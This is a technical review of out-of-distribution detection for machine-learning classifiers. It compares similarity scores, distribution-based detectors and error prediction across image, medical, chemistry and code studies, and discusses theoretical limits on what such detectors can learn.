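Many OOD researchers reject errors as the target. *One Model, Many Behaviors* treats the softmax score's sensitivity to errors as a weakness, because a detector should respond to a change of distribution whether or not the model's answers are right. Li and colleagues' 2025 critique of OOD detection likewise separates uncertainty about an input's label from uncertainty about its origin. A classifier can be uncertain how to label an ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, even though the photograph comes from the training distribution. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The distinction matters in practice because a doctor might resolve an ambiguous scan with a second look, while a new disease needs investigation.

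*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, also defends a definition based on the distribution, on the grounds that a model has no basis for a prediction when an input has almost no probability under the training distribution. This argument is convincing for unknown classes but less so for altered images, since an accuracy of 80% on brightened photographs in ten classes is far too high to be luck.

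The more practical objection concerns unforeseen data. Guérin and colleagues consider error detection easy to evaluate because researchers can use labelled datasets to see where the model is wrong. That is true of a benchmark, but nobody can label a model's errors on a disease that has not yet appeared. Developers also cannot collect a representative sample of future inputs. Li and colleagues note that in autonomous driving, for example, the foreign inputs are different each time. An OOD detector does not need such a sample if it draws a boundary around the known data, as Hodge and colleagues suggest.

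Developers can also fit a failure detector without examples of foreign data, as Guérin and colleagues did. But they can't learn from known data how often the accepted answers will be wrong after a shift. The shift that makes the model fail can also make the error predictor fail. *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (2022) gives an example of this, using a method that predicts a network's failure rate on new data. An animal classifier failed on 20% of one outside dataset and 15% of another. Both datasets were among the largest shifts in the study, but the method did not predict a high failure rate for either.

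OOD detectors have the same weakness when developers tune them on sample outliers. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, then tested them with handwritten digits instead. They measured F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, for accepting correct answers and rejecting everything else. The threshold on softmax confidence scored 24.4, compared with 27.2 for the best threshold on the test data. The threshold on ReAct, an OOD score, scored 24.9 compared with a best possible 30.3, a gap about twice as large.

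## Whether similarity, distribution membership and error can stand in for one another

Similarity estimation and OOD detection often use the same number, such as the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. This distance measures similarity using only the input and the training data, but what it implies about where the input came from also depends on what other sources are possible. For example, a patient who is 2.05 metres tall is more likely to be a visitor if the town is hosting a basketball tournament, but the tournament doesn't change his similarity to the hospital's earlier patients. Failure detection differs from both because it concerns the output of one particular model.

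| | Similarity estimation | OOD detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | New data with the training data | The training distribution with other possible sources of the input | A model's output with the correct answer |
| Output | A number on a continuous scale | A verdict, ID or OOD | A chance of error, or a decision to accept or reject |
| Needs a threshold? | No | Yes | Only to accept or reject |
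| Needs an alternative distribution? | No | Yes, at least an assumed one | No |
| Needs a particular model? | No | No | Yes |

Many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors use a classifier's embeddings or confidence, but only as a means of judging whether an input is OOD. Every such judgement depends on an assumption about how OOD inputs are distributed, even when that assumption is unstated. For example, flagging the inputs with the lowest density under the training distribution is the best policy only if OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere in the input space.

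### An example with two bell curves

Li and colleagues, in their 2025 critique of OOD detection, use an example in which each input is a single number. The ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the OOD data follow N(2,1). Dividing one density by the other shows how much likelier an input x is under the OOD distribution:

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) = exp(2x − 2)

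The table applies this to two inputs.

| Input | Density under ID | Density under OOD | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0000015 | ID, by a factor of about 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | OOD, by a factor of 2.7 |

The input −3 is rare in the training data but would be far rarer in the OOD data. The input 1.5 is common in the training data but 2.7 times as likely in the OOD data. If both sources supply equally many inputs, the chance that 1.5 is OOD is 2.7 / (2.7 + 1), or 73%. If only one input in ten is OOD, the chance falls to 23%.

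A different OOD distribution can reverse both classifications without changing either input's distance from the training data. If the OOD data follow N(−2,1) instead, the input −3 is 55 times more likely to be OOD than ID, and the input 1.5 is about 150 times more likely to be ID than OOD.

A developer who knows that the OOD data lie to the right can rank inputs by x, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for ranking by distance from zero. If the OOD data lie to the left instead, ranking by x gives 0.08, while ranking by distance still gives 0.86. Distance is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who does not know where the OOD data lie, although it is somewhat less accurate than a ranking based on that knowledge.

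Li and colleagues also use the example to show that a better model of the training data can be a worse detector. Suppose a developer models the ID data as N(μ,1) and flags low-density inputs. The true value, μ = 0, fits the data best and gives the AUROC of 0.86. Moving μ to −1 worsens the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the model's centre is now farther from the OOD data. They found the same pattern in embeddings of ImageNet photographs. As they gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that ignores how the embeddings vary, the fit to the ID data worsened, but detection of photographs of unknown classes steadily improved.

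You can't tell from either density where a model makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier divides inputs into "low" and "high" at 0, but the correct boundary is 0.1. It is wrong only on inputs between 0 and 0.1, which are among the most familiar. Its error rate is 4.0% on the ID data and 0.6% on the OOD data. Filtering out the most unusual inputs would discard only correct answers.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

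According to Li and colleagues, most out-of-distribution detectors do not estimate the probability that an input comes from outside the training distribution. Distance scores measure how atypical the input's embedding is, and confidence scores measure how uncertain the classifier is between known labels. Either can detect an out-of-distribution input only if the classifier has learned features that distinguish it from the training data, and ordinary training does not optimise for such features.

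A network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence scores cannot recover the lost distinction because the network calculates them from the same embeddings. In a similar test, a classifier of cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it labelled real trucks.

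Li and colleagues then measured how much information the embeddings contain about whether an image is ID or OOD. For several networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a simple linear classifier, the "oracle", on labelled embeddings of both kinds of image and tested it on others. A real detector never has labelled examples of both, so they treat the oracle's errors as errors that no distance score could avoid.

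Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, partly because they could not identify which features to use. When the team restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in the embeddings that worked best for a given OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions differed between datasets, so no one can choose them in advance without knowing what OOD data will arrive. For example, the directions that helped detect unknown ImageNet-like classes made it harder to detect textures and photographs of plants and animals.

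Confidence scores do not reliably distinguish ambiguous in-distribution (ID) photographs from photographs of unknown classes, and they are about as high for photographs of striped textures as for ordinary ID images. Across 14 models and three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, the largest softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

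Ensemble disagreement and an added "unknown" class are possible remedies, but both have limits. The members of an ensemble disagree less as the training data grow, even on inputs that are as foreign as before. An "unknown" class requires examples of unknown things. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

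Increasing model size reduces the problem slowly. ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model in the study, was pretrained on internet-scale data but still had an oracle error of more than 5% on unknown ImageNet-like classes. With softmax confidence as the score, its FPR95 on those images was 56%, compared with 77% for the much smaller ResNet-50.

There is also no single correct level of detail for judging whether an input is foreign. Li and colleagues describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that learns the frequency of every breed gives a typical dog one hundredth the probability it gives a typical cat. For a user who wants to detect other animals, dogs and cats should count as equally familiar.

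### How far the criticism affects practical use

The argument rules out a general guarantee, but a detector may still be useful. An oracle error of 5% still corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95, and this limit applies only to a linear classifier using one network's embeddings. The more serious problem in practice is that detectors perform far worse than the oracle.

Some apparent failures are faults in the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents and obtained an AUROC of only 0.326. The benchmark treated memos as the OOD class, but memos were in both the underlying model's training data and the ID examples used to fit the detector, so the detector was correct to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from training and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911.

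Correcting the benchmark did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. On 19 corrected tests, a linear classifier with access to OOD examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. The gap was small for memos, where the best detector scored 0.94 and the classifier 0.99, and much larger for messages from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60 and the classifier 0.88.

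Newer and larger models have not solved the problem either. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, so they should share the general look of the ID images. Every supervised model in the benchmark, including the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3-7B, had an FPR95 above 50% with each of the 21 detectors.

How much this matters depends on whether accepting a foreign input leads to a wrong answer. For unknown classes, such as the dogs, it always does. But Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Screening inputs by the model's confidence scores let through about 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a second dataset of image captions. The screening failed to detect the new source, but SNLI has the same task and labels, so the model may have classified many of those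 pairs correctly.

The criticism therefore applies most strongly to using a score to certify where an input came from, or to detect unknown classes that resemble known ones. A score that does poorly at both tasks might still help to filter out errors, but that has to be tested separately.

### Studies in which error grows with distance

Some of the clearest evidence linking similarity to error comes from chemistry. *CAESAR models for developmental toxicity* scored each test compound by its average similarity to the three most similar compounds in the study's data. The mean score was 0.829 for the 49 compounds the model classified correctly and 0.717 for the nine it got wrong (p = 0.0001). If the scores are normally distributed within each group, a randomly chosen misclassified compound would score lower than a randomly chosen correctly classified one about 86% of the time, though this estimate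 is very uncertain because there were only nine errors.

*Quantitative surface field analysis* reports a similar pattern for models that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. On a logarithmic scale, the average error was about 0.5 when the test molecules differed from training molecules by only a few atoms, about 0.7 in cases that chemists usually consider challenging, and 0.9 to 1.5 on large collections from a public database. An error of 0.5 means the predicted binding constant is wrong by a factor of three, and an error of 1.5 means a factor of 32. Even on the large collections, the models still ranked molecules usefully and found potent ones with new structures.

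Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of distance from the training data from that of difficulty, because unusual molecules may be hard to predict for other reasons. *Ion mobility collision cross-section atlas for known and unknown metabolite annotation* comes closer to separating them with an experiment. The model predicts a molecule's collision cross-section, a measure of its effective size as it drifts through a gas. For each of five broad chemical classes, such as lipids, the researchers removed the class from the training data, retrained the model and compared its errors. The average error was 3.14% for classes missing from the training data and 1.63% for those included, while the errors for the other classes stayed about the same. The molecules were no harder than before, so the loss of similar training examples must explain most of the increase.

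A neural network's error could plausibly grow with distance from the training data because its predictions become closer to guesses. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured shift by how easily a small classifier could tell new data from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' predictions moved to the best answer they could have given without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of about 10% for each. This happens because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so constants stored in the network increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues found the pattern across eight datasets, but not for adversarial inputs, and the confident predictions for striped textures do not fit it either.

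Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem in Early Disease Onset*, tested whether rejecting patients unlike those in the training data improves medical predictions. They trained models on health checks from the Japanese city of Hirosaki to predict who would develop a disease within a year, then applied them to people in Wakayama. They scored how dissimilar each record was by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the Hirosaki data. Rejecting 31% of the Wakayama records raised the AUROC for diabetes from 0.80 to 0.90, and rejecting 34% raised it for dyslipidaemia (abnormal blood fats) from 0.70 to 0.76. These rejection rates gave the highest AUROC on the Wakayama data itself, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

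For hypertension, the same filter barely changed the AUROC. The AUROC had fallen by only 0.02 in the move to Wakayama, compared with 0.11 for diabetes and 0.09 for dyslipidaemia, so the filter had little loss to recover. The people were similarly far from the training data in all three cases, but that distance affected the AUROC less for hypertension than for the other two diseases.

The gain for diabetes also has a drawback that the AUROC does not show. Among people who went on to develop diabetes, those the filter rejected had lower HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, than those it kept. HbA1c was the model's most influential variable, so the filter probably removed many future patients whom the model would have missed. Those patients would still need another test.

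*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025), a study of photographs, separates error from origin most clearly. It accepted a classifier's answer only if enough ImageNet training images lay within a set distance of the new image, measured between embeddings from a separate network, DINOv2. The table shows results for one classifier, DeiT-Base, on the re-collected ImageNet test set and on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions. The average gain is taken over all levels of coverage from 10% to 100%.

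| | New ImageNet test set | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without filtering | 70% | 27% |
| Average gain from filtering | about 14 points | about 16 points |
| Share of the largest possible gain | 45% | 21% |
| AUROC for telling the dataset from ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.85 |

On the new ImageNet test set, distance from the training data was useful for finding errors but nearly useless for detecting the new source. Both the old and new test sets contain some images that are far from the training data, and these tend to be the hard ones. On ObjectNet, distance was much better at detecting the source, but the average gain in accuracy was about the same. That gain varied widely between groups of classes, so the difference between 14 and 16 points means little.

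### Averages and individual predictions

Distance usually predicts the accuracy of whole datasets better than the correctness of single answers. *TabMF* (2026) describes a network that turns an entire table of data into an embedding. On nine prediction tasks, the distance between the embeddings of ID and OOD tables had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published loss of accuracy. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, and swapping four separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of nine tasks would give 0.933. The relationship is strong, but it is based on only nine tasks.

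*MIST* (2025) examines a network that estimates, from a sample, how much information one variable carries about another. The rank correlation between a dataset's distance from its ten nearest training datasets and the squared error was about 0.68. Most of the datasets that distance ranked wrongly were close to the training data, where errors were small anyway. Distance was therefore better at flagging distant datasets as likely to have larger errors than at ranking familiar ones by error.

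The link was weaker for climate emulators, networks that imitate slow physical simulations. In *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026), the correlation between the size of the shift and the growth in error was 0.57 for the northern mid-latitudes and 0.27 for emulators trained on data from March to May. With these correlations, a straight line would account for 32% and 7% of the variation in error growth, respectively.

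Grouping inputs can make a weak predictor of error look strong. Suppose we sort inputs by distance into six equal groups, and the error rates are 10%, 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% and 20%. The correlation between group number and error rate is 1, but if we use the group number to pick out individual errors, the AUROC is only 0.58. A hospital could use this score to tell that its most unusual patients get worse predictions on average, but not to decide which predictions to trust.

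### Cases in which distance misleads

A dataset can be very different from the training data and still be easy to classify. Suppose a model has learned to recognise animals in many settings, and the new data contain only cats in front of a white wall. A second classifier could tell the two datasets apart almost perfectly, so the estimated distance between them would be close to its maximum. The model might still do better on the new data than on its own test set, because a cat is easy to recognise against a plain background.

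Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, found cases where a language model scored higher on a different dataset than on the one it was trained on. They trained a model on each of 12 datasets and tested it on that dataset and two others for the same task. A model trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, correctly answered 49% of the test questions from that set and 84% of those from another set, QASC. A model trained to find answers in news articles scored 0.66 on its own test data and 0.77 on SQuAD, a different reading test.

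Pokharel and Agrawal still consider distance promising, because one measure, the Wasserstein distance, tracked performance in 10 of the 12 cases. However, each case compares only three test sets, which weakens the evidence. Some of the largest drops in performance may also be unrelated to how similar the texts are. Models trained on film or business reviews scored 0.16 to 0.21 on certain other review datasets, although guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give 0.5. Scores that far below chance suggest that two datasets used opposite codes for the labels.

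The direction of a shift can matter as well as its size. In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025) studied models that predict extreme growth of Californian wildfires. They trained a classifier to tell climates apart and used it to measure shift on the zero-to-two scale used in domain adaptation. The distance from today's climate was 0.405 for the pre-industrial climate and 1.378 for a very hot future. The models' typical calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual frequencies, was five times as large in the future climate.

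The pre-industrial climate is cooler than the other scenario as well as closer to today's climate, so its smaller error may not be due to distance alone. Within the historical data, the calibration error was about 35 times as large at the highest temperatures as at the lowest. A cold climate could therefore be far from today's and still be easy to predict. Two scenarios are too few to separate the effects of distance and heat.

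Closeness to the training data can even signal a higher risk of error. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) tested models that detect security flaws in code. Their data paired each flawed function with its repaired version, which often differed by only a few characters. The share of repaired functions wrongly flagged as flawed rose from 9.4% in the tenth farthest from flawed training examples to 58.8% in the closest tenth. The closest functions resembled training examples with the opposite label.

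The same study also shows that the largest shift does not always reduce accuracy the most. Code with flaws disclosed in a later year lay farthest from the training data, but accuracy fell most on code from unfamiliar software projects.

Measures that use the model's answers can avoid some of these errors. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) found that the distance between datasets does not always track accuracy, and that how clearly the new inputs separate into classes in the network's embeddings is a better guide. The cats in front of a white wall would score well on such a measure, although a model that separates the classes cleanly can still assign them the wrong labels.

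*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alarm meant to go off only for harmful shifts. It works with models that read a labelled table and predict labels for new rows without further training. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a batch of new rows while still predicting some labelled in-distribution (ID) rows correctly. If the new rows are like the ID rows, doing both is hard and the error on the ID rows stays high. If the model can easily do both, that error is low and the alarm goes off.

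Across 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. Its signal grew with the loss of accuracy rather than with the size of the shift. The supporting theorem covers only very large shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where the team checked it. The method also works only on whole batches, so it cannot identify individual bad predictions.

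### Testing the proxy for a given model

A similarity score is a fair proxy for error if the correct label for a given input has not changed and the score uses the features that the answer depends on. SAGE's flipped digits violate the first condition. The second often fails in chemistry. Subtle differences between nearly identical structures can determine whether a compound is toxic, but *Review of the state of science* notes that similarity between molecules depends on how they are described, and that a description can miss such differences.

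The new data must also vary enough in their distance from the training data. If all are close, the remaining errors probably have other causes, such as ambiguous inputs or overlapping classes. Finally, inputs should get harder with distance. This is likely when the model has to extrapolate to molecules of an unknown class, but not when the new data are a narrow and easy part of the task.

A developer can check how performance relates to distance directly, using labelled data from the place where the model will work. *CaliPPer* (2026), which covers models that predict molecular binding, sorts labelled test cases by distance into four to eight equal groups. It then calculates how strongly performance correlates with distance and how steeply performance falls as distance increases. Two models can have the same correlation even if accuracy drops by two points from the nearest group to the farthest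 in one and by thirty points in the other.

The groups must be fairly large. With 100 cases in each, error rates of 10% in the nearest group and 20% in the farthest differ by ten points with a standard error of five, which is only just enough to rule out chance. The developer should settle on the distance measure and the groups before looking at the labels, since trying many versions will eventually produce a convincing slope by luck.

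The developer also needs the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones, and the error rate at each level of coverage, to justify using the score on individual cases. These results should be compared with those for softmax confidence, which requires no extra computation and is often better at finding errors. Distance adds information if it still predicts errors among answers with equal confidence; otherwise, the developer can drop it for this purpose.

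The result applies to the kind of shift present in the labelled data. Repeating the test at several sites shows whether the slope is stable. Removing whole groups from the training data, as in the collision cross-section study, shows whether a lack of similar examples causes the errors. If the model loses accuracy on a group only after the group is removed from training, distance can reveal the problem. If the group was just as hard when the training data included it, the developer needs a score for difficulty instead.

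## Whether a detector tested on known shifts works on unknown ones

Developers can test an OOD detector only on data they already have. They pick a few out-of-distribution datasets, often tune the detector on some of them, and publish its AUROC or FPR95. When the detector is in use, at a hospital for example, it receives data from other sources. The published figure is useful there only if the detector does about as well on that data.

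A detector's test result can depend heavily on which datasets the developers pick. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, gathered 200 image datasets, including butterflies, faces and satellite pictures, and used them as out-of-distribution data for a CIFAR-10 classifier. On 150 of them, the AUROC of ODIN, a refinement of the softmax baseline, ranged from about 0.57 to 1.00. If a developer tests on five datasets that are a random sample of the shifts to come, the chance that none are from the hardest tenth is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Getting this chance below 5% takes 29 datasets.

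### Testing on a third dataset

One way to build a detector is to train an ordinary classifier on examples of ID and foreign data. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) showed that the usual test of such a detector can be misleading. It used one dataset as the ID data, a second as the foreign data for fitting the detector, and a third as the foreign data for testing it. For example, one can choose the softmax threshold that best separates handwritten digits from letters, then measure how accurately it separates digits from pictures of clothing.

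Guessing would score 50%, because each test gave equal weight to ID and foreign images. The ordinary classifier was almost perfect when only two datasets were used, but its accuracy averaged 68% on a third. It had learned to tell two collections apart, which is easier than telling one collection from everything else. Across 308 combinations of datasets, the two-dataset test overestimated accuracy most for the detectors with the most freedom to adapt to the second dataset. ODIN did best on larger, more realistic images, but its accuracy on them averaged below 80%.

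### Why no detector works for every shift

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether a better algorithm could avoid such failures. They consider a set of possible situations, each consisting of an ID and an OOD distribution. They call OOD detection learnable for that set if some algorithm, given only ID samples, approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation as the number of samples grows.

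Overlap between the two distributions makes this impossible. Let α be the share of foreign inputs. The algorithm never sees foreign data, so it has to return the same detector whatever α is. That detector must be close to the best for every α at once, which requires

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) · lowest ID error + α · lowest OOD error

The right-hand side is zero because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID data, and one that rejects everything makes none on OOD data. But if both distributions can produce the same inputs, every detector misclassifies some of them, so the left-hand side is above zero.

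Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible without any overlap, if the detector comes from a class of limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that removing this limit does not help. A simplified version of the argument uses inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1:

1. ID inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, except for a gap one millionth wide. All foreign inputs fall inside the gap.
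2. A developer collects 1,000 ID samples. Even if there were no gap, the chance that any of them would land in a given stretch that narrow is only 0.1%. The samples therefore look the same wherever the gap is.
3. The detector has to accept nearly the whole range, or it would reject many ID inputs.
4. If the gap lies in the accepted part, the detector accepts every foreign input.
5. A much larger sample would reveal a gap of this width, but not a still narrower one. No sample size is enough for every possible gap.

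Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in all such situations. If one input in ten is foreign, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

Detection becomes learnable again if the developer can rule out narrow gaps. Suppose foreign inputs are always more than 0.01 away from any ID input. The gap must then be at least 0.02 wide, and 1,000 samples would almost certainly be enough to find it. A detector that accepts only inputs within 0.01 of a training sample never accepts a foreign one. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works in general when the minimum distance is known, and that a known limit on how sharply one of the two densities can change has a similar effect. However, the minimum distance is an assumption about foreign data, so ID samples can't confirm it.

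Fang and colleagues found another exception. Detectors built from standard neural networks can learn the task if the distributions don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is technically finite, but a 32 × 32 pixel colour image can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms, so the exception is of little practical use. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector and that different situations need different algorithms.

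### How much of a reported gain survives

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much worse detectors perform when the foreign data come from a new source. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, and fitted each detector in two ways. In the first, they fitted it on half of a foreign dataset and tested it on the other half. This is the usual check, and it rules out memorising individual images. In the second, they fitted it on all the other foreign datasets and tested it on the same images. They repeated this for every foreign dataset, five for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100, and averaged the results.

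For comparison, they devised a score called VarRatio, which involves no foreign data and no adjustable constant:

score = ln(smallest d_c) − ln(variance of d_c across classes)

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image's embedding to the mean of class c. A familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from the others, which gives a low score. The table shows the average AUROC.

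| What the developer fits | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, held-out dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear function of the embedding | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| Neural network on the embedding | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.745 |

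On ImageNet, the linear detector seemed to improve on VarRatio by 0.098, but the gain fell to 0.025 on a held-out dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 0.137 became a loss of 0.061. The difference was even larger at a fixed threshold. The linear detector's FPR95 on ImageNet was 5.0% when it had seen the foreign dataset and 35.3% when it had not. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 26.2% to 79.8%, which was worse than VarRatio's 72.7%.

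Ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorises its examples, does not explain these losses. Lee and Kang kept the same 13 summary scores as input and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000. AUROC on held-out ImageNet datasets fell only from 0.902 to 0.898.

### Why the detector learns to recognise datasets

The losses depend mainly on whether the detector can identify which known class an image resembles. For example, if many images in a foreign collection of textures lie near the ImageNet class "honeycomb", a detector fitted on half of that collection can learn to label images near "honeycomb" as foreign. This works on the other half but doesn't help detect foreign photographs of plants.

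To test this explanation, Lee and Kang gave a linear detector the distances from each image to all the classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted by size. Both lists contain the same numbers, but sorting hides which class each distance belongs to. The gap between the two kinds of test fell from 0.083 with the fixed order to 0.031 with the sorted list on ImageNet, and from 0.168 to 0.068 on CIFAR-100.

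For linear detectors, the gap follows from geometry. The detector looks along the direction from the average ID input to the average foreign input it was fitted on. Let L be the distance between the ID average and that of the new foreign dataset, in units of the normal spread, and let θ be the angle between the directions to the new dataset and to the fitting datasets. The detector separates the new dataset by L if it was fitted on it and by L · cos θ if it was not, so

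loss of separation = L · (1 − cos θ)

If the data form bell curves, a separation of L = 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98. In Lee and Kang's measurements, cos θ averaged 0.42 for inputs that reveal the class and 0.91 for inputs that hide it. At those averages, AUROC on the new dataset would fall to 0.81 for the first kind of input and 0.97 for the second. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

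A single constant is safe to tune because it can't store information about a dataset. Here it sets the balance between two general quantities, the distance to the nearest class and the variance of the distances, neither of which reveals the class. When Lee and Kang chose the constant on the OpenOOD benchmark's validation dataset, the average gap was practically zero on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. When they chose it on the same dataset as the test, the gap was 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100. Tuning also helped little, since the best AUROC on ImageNet with a safely chosen constant was 0.894, against 0.891 for VarRatio.

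Some older results may be inflated for the same reason. Lee and Kang point out that the 2018 Mahalanobis detector combines scores from several layers using weights that were fitted separately for each foreign dataset.

### Artefacts that detectors overlook

Even a detector fitted without foreign data can do well on one kind of foreign image and badly on another that differs only in colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink or a colour chart. Most detectors did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to the lesion. For example, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

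The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. In the skin images, AUROC for dissimilar colours was lower by an average of 0.071 for detectors that use the network's hidden layers and 0.015 for those that mainly use its output. The missed artefacts mattered because the lesion classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

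Red and black marks might also differ in size or position, so the team recoloured the charts digitally. Most detectors still did better on lesion-coloured charts. An experiment with chest X-rays showed that the effect depends on the features the network has learned to use. The team trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When the team darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the score detected dark squares better.

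A likely cause is that the artefacts' colour tended to affect directions in which embeddings normally vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Anthony and colleagues used images with charts to identify the five directions most sensitive to colour, then removed those directions from the embeddings. This reduced the gap between ink colours for several detectors. Varying the colours during training had inconsistent effects, and strong variation reduced accuracy by 5.5 points.

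The experiments cover only colour and brightness, and only artefacts that are fairly hard to detect. Large colour charts were easy to detect whatever their colour. Still, a developer who had tested a detector only on red ink would have overestimated its performance on black ink, even if they had used thousands of test images.

### Other classifiers and other kinds of data

The best detector also depends on the classifier it is used with. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared scores on image datasets with 10 to 200 classes. For a network trained from scratch, the energy score was among the best when the out-of-distribution data were close to the training data. With more classes and larger shifts, scores based on typical class features or on the distance to the decision boundary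 did better. Scores based on typical class features helped less with a large pretrained network.

They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. By a measure similar to the AURC, it worsened the best result in eight of nine tests with 10 classes and improved it in all nine with 200. They attribute this to the number of classes, but the two datasets also contain different images. CIFAR-100 allows a fairer comparison because the same images can be labelled with either its 100 classes or a few broad groups of them. Dropout helped in five of nine tests with each set of labels, which suggests that the number of classes is not the whole explanation.

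On tabular medical data, detectors perform very differently on large and small shifts. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) used two databases of intensive care patients, eICU and MIMIC-IV. For a large shift, it treated one database as ID and the other as foreign. For a small one, it split a single database, for example by treating patients over 70 as ID and younger ones as foreign. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors that learn the distribution of the ID data. A normalising flow is a model that, like Glow, calculates a probability density.

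| ID data | Foreign data | Autoencoder | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, younger | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, younger | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| MIMIC-IV, one care unit | MIMIC-IV, other units | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The flow detected one shift perfectly but did much worse than guessing on another. Some scores based on a classifier's confidence also did worse than guessing when MIMIC-IV was the in-distribution data, because the classifier was more confident about the foreign patients than about those in MIMIC-IV. This did not happen with a transformer, a different type of network.

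### What a detector can do about named shifts

A detector can be useful without working on every shift. The autoencoder's results suggest that it could detect when someone has mistakenly connected a hospital's model to a database with different recording practices. The hospital would need another method to detect younger patients, and checking the recorded age would be simpler than using any detector.

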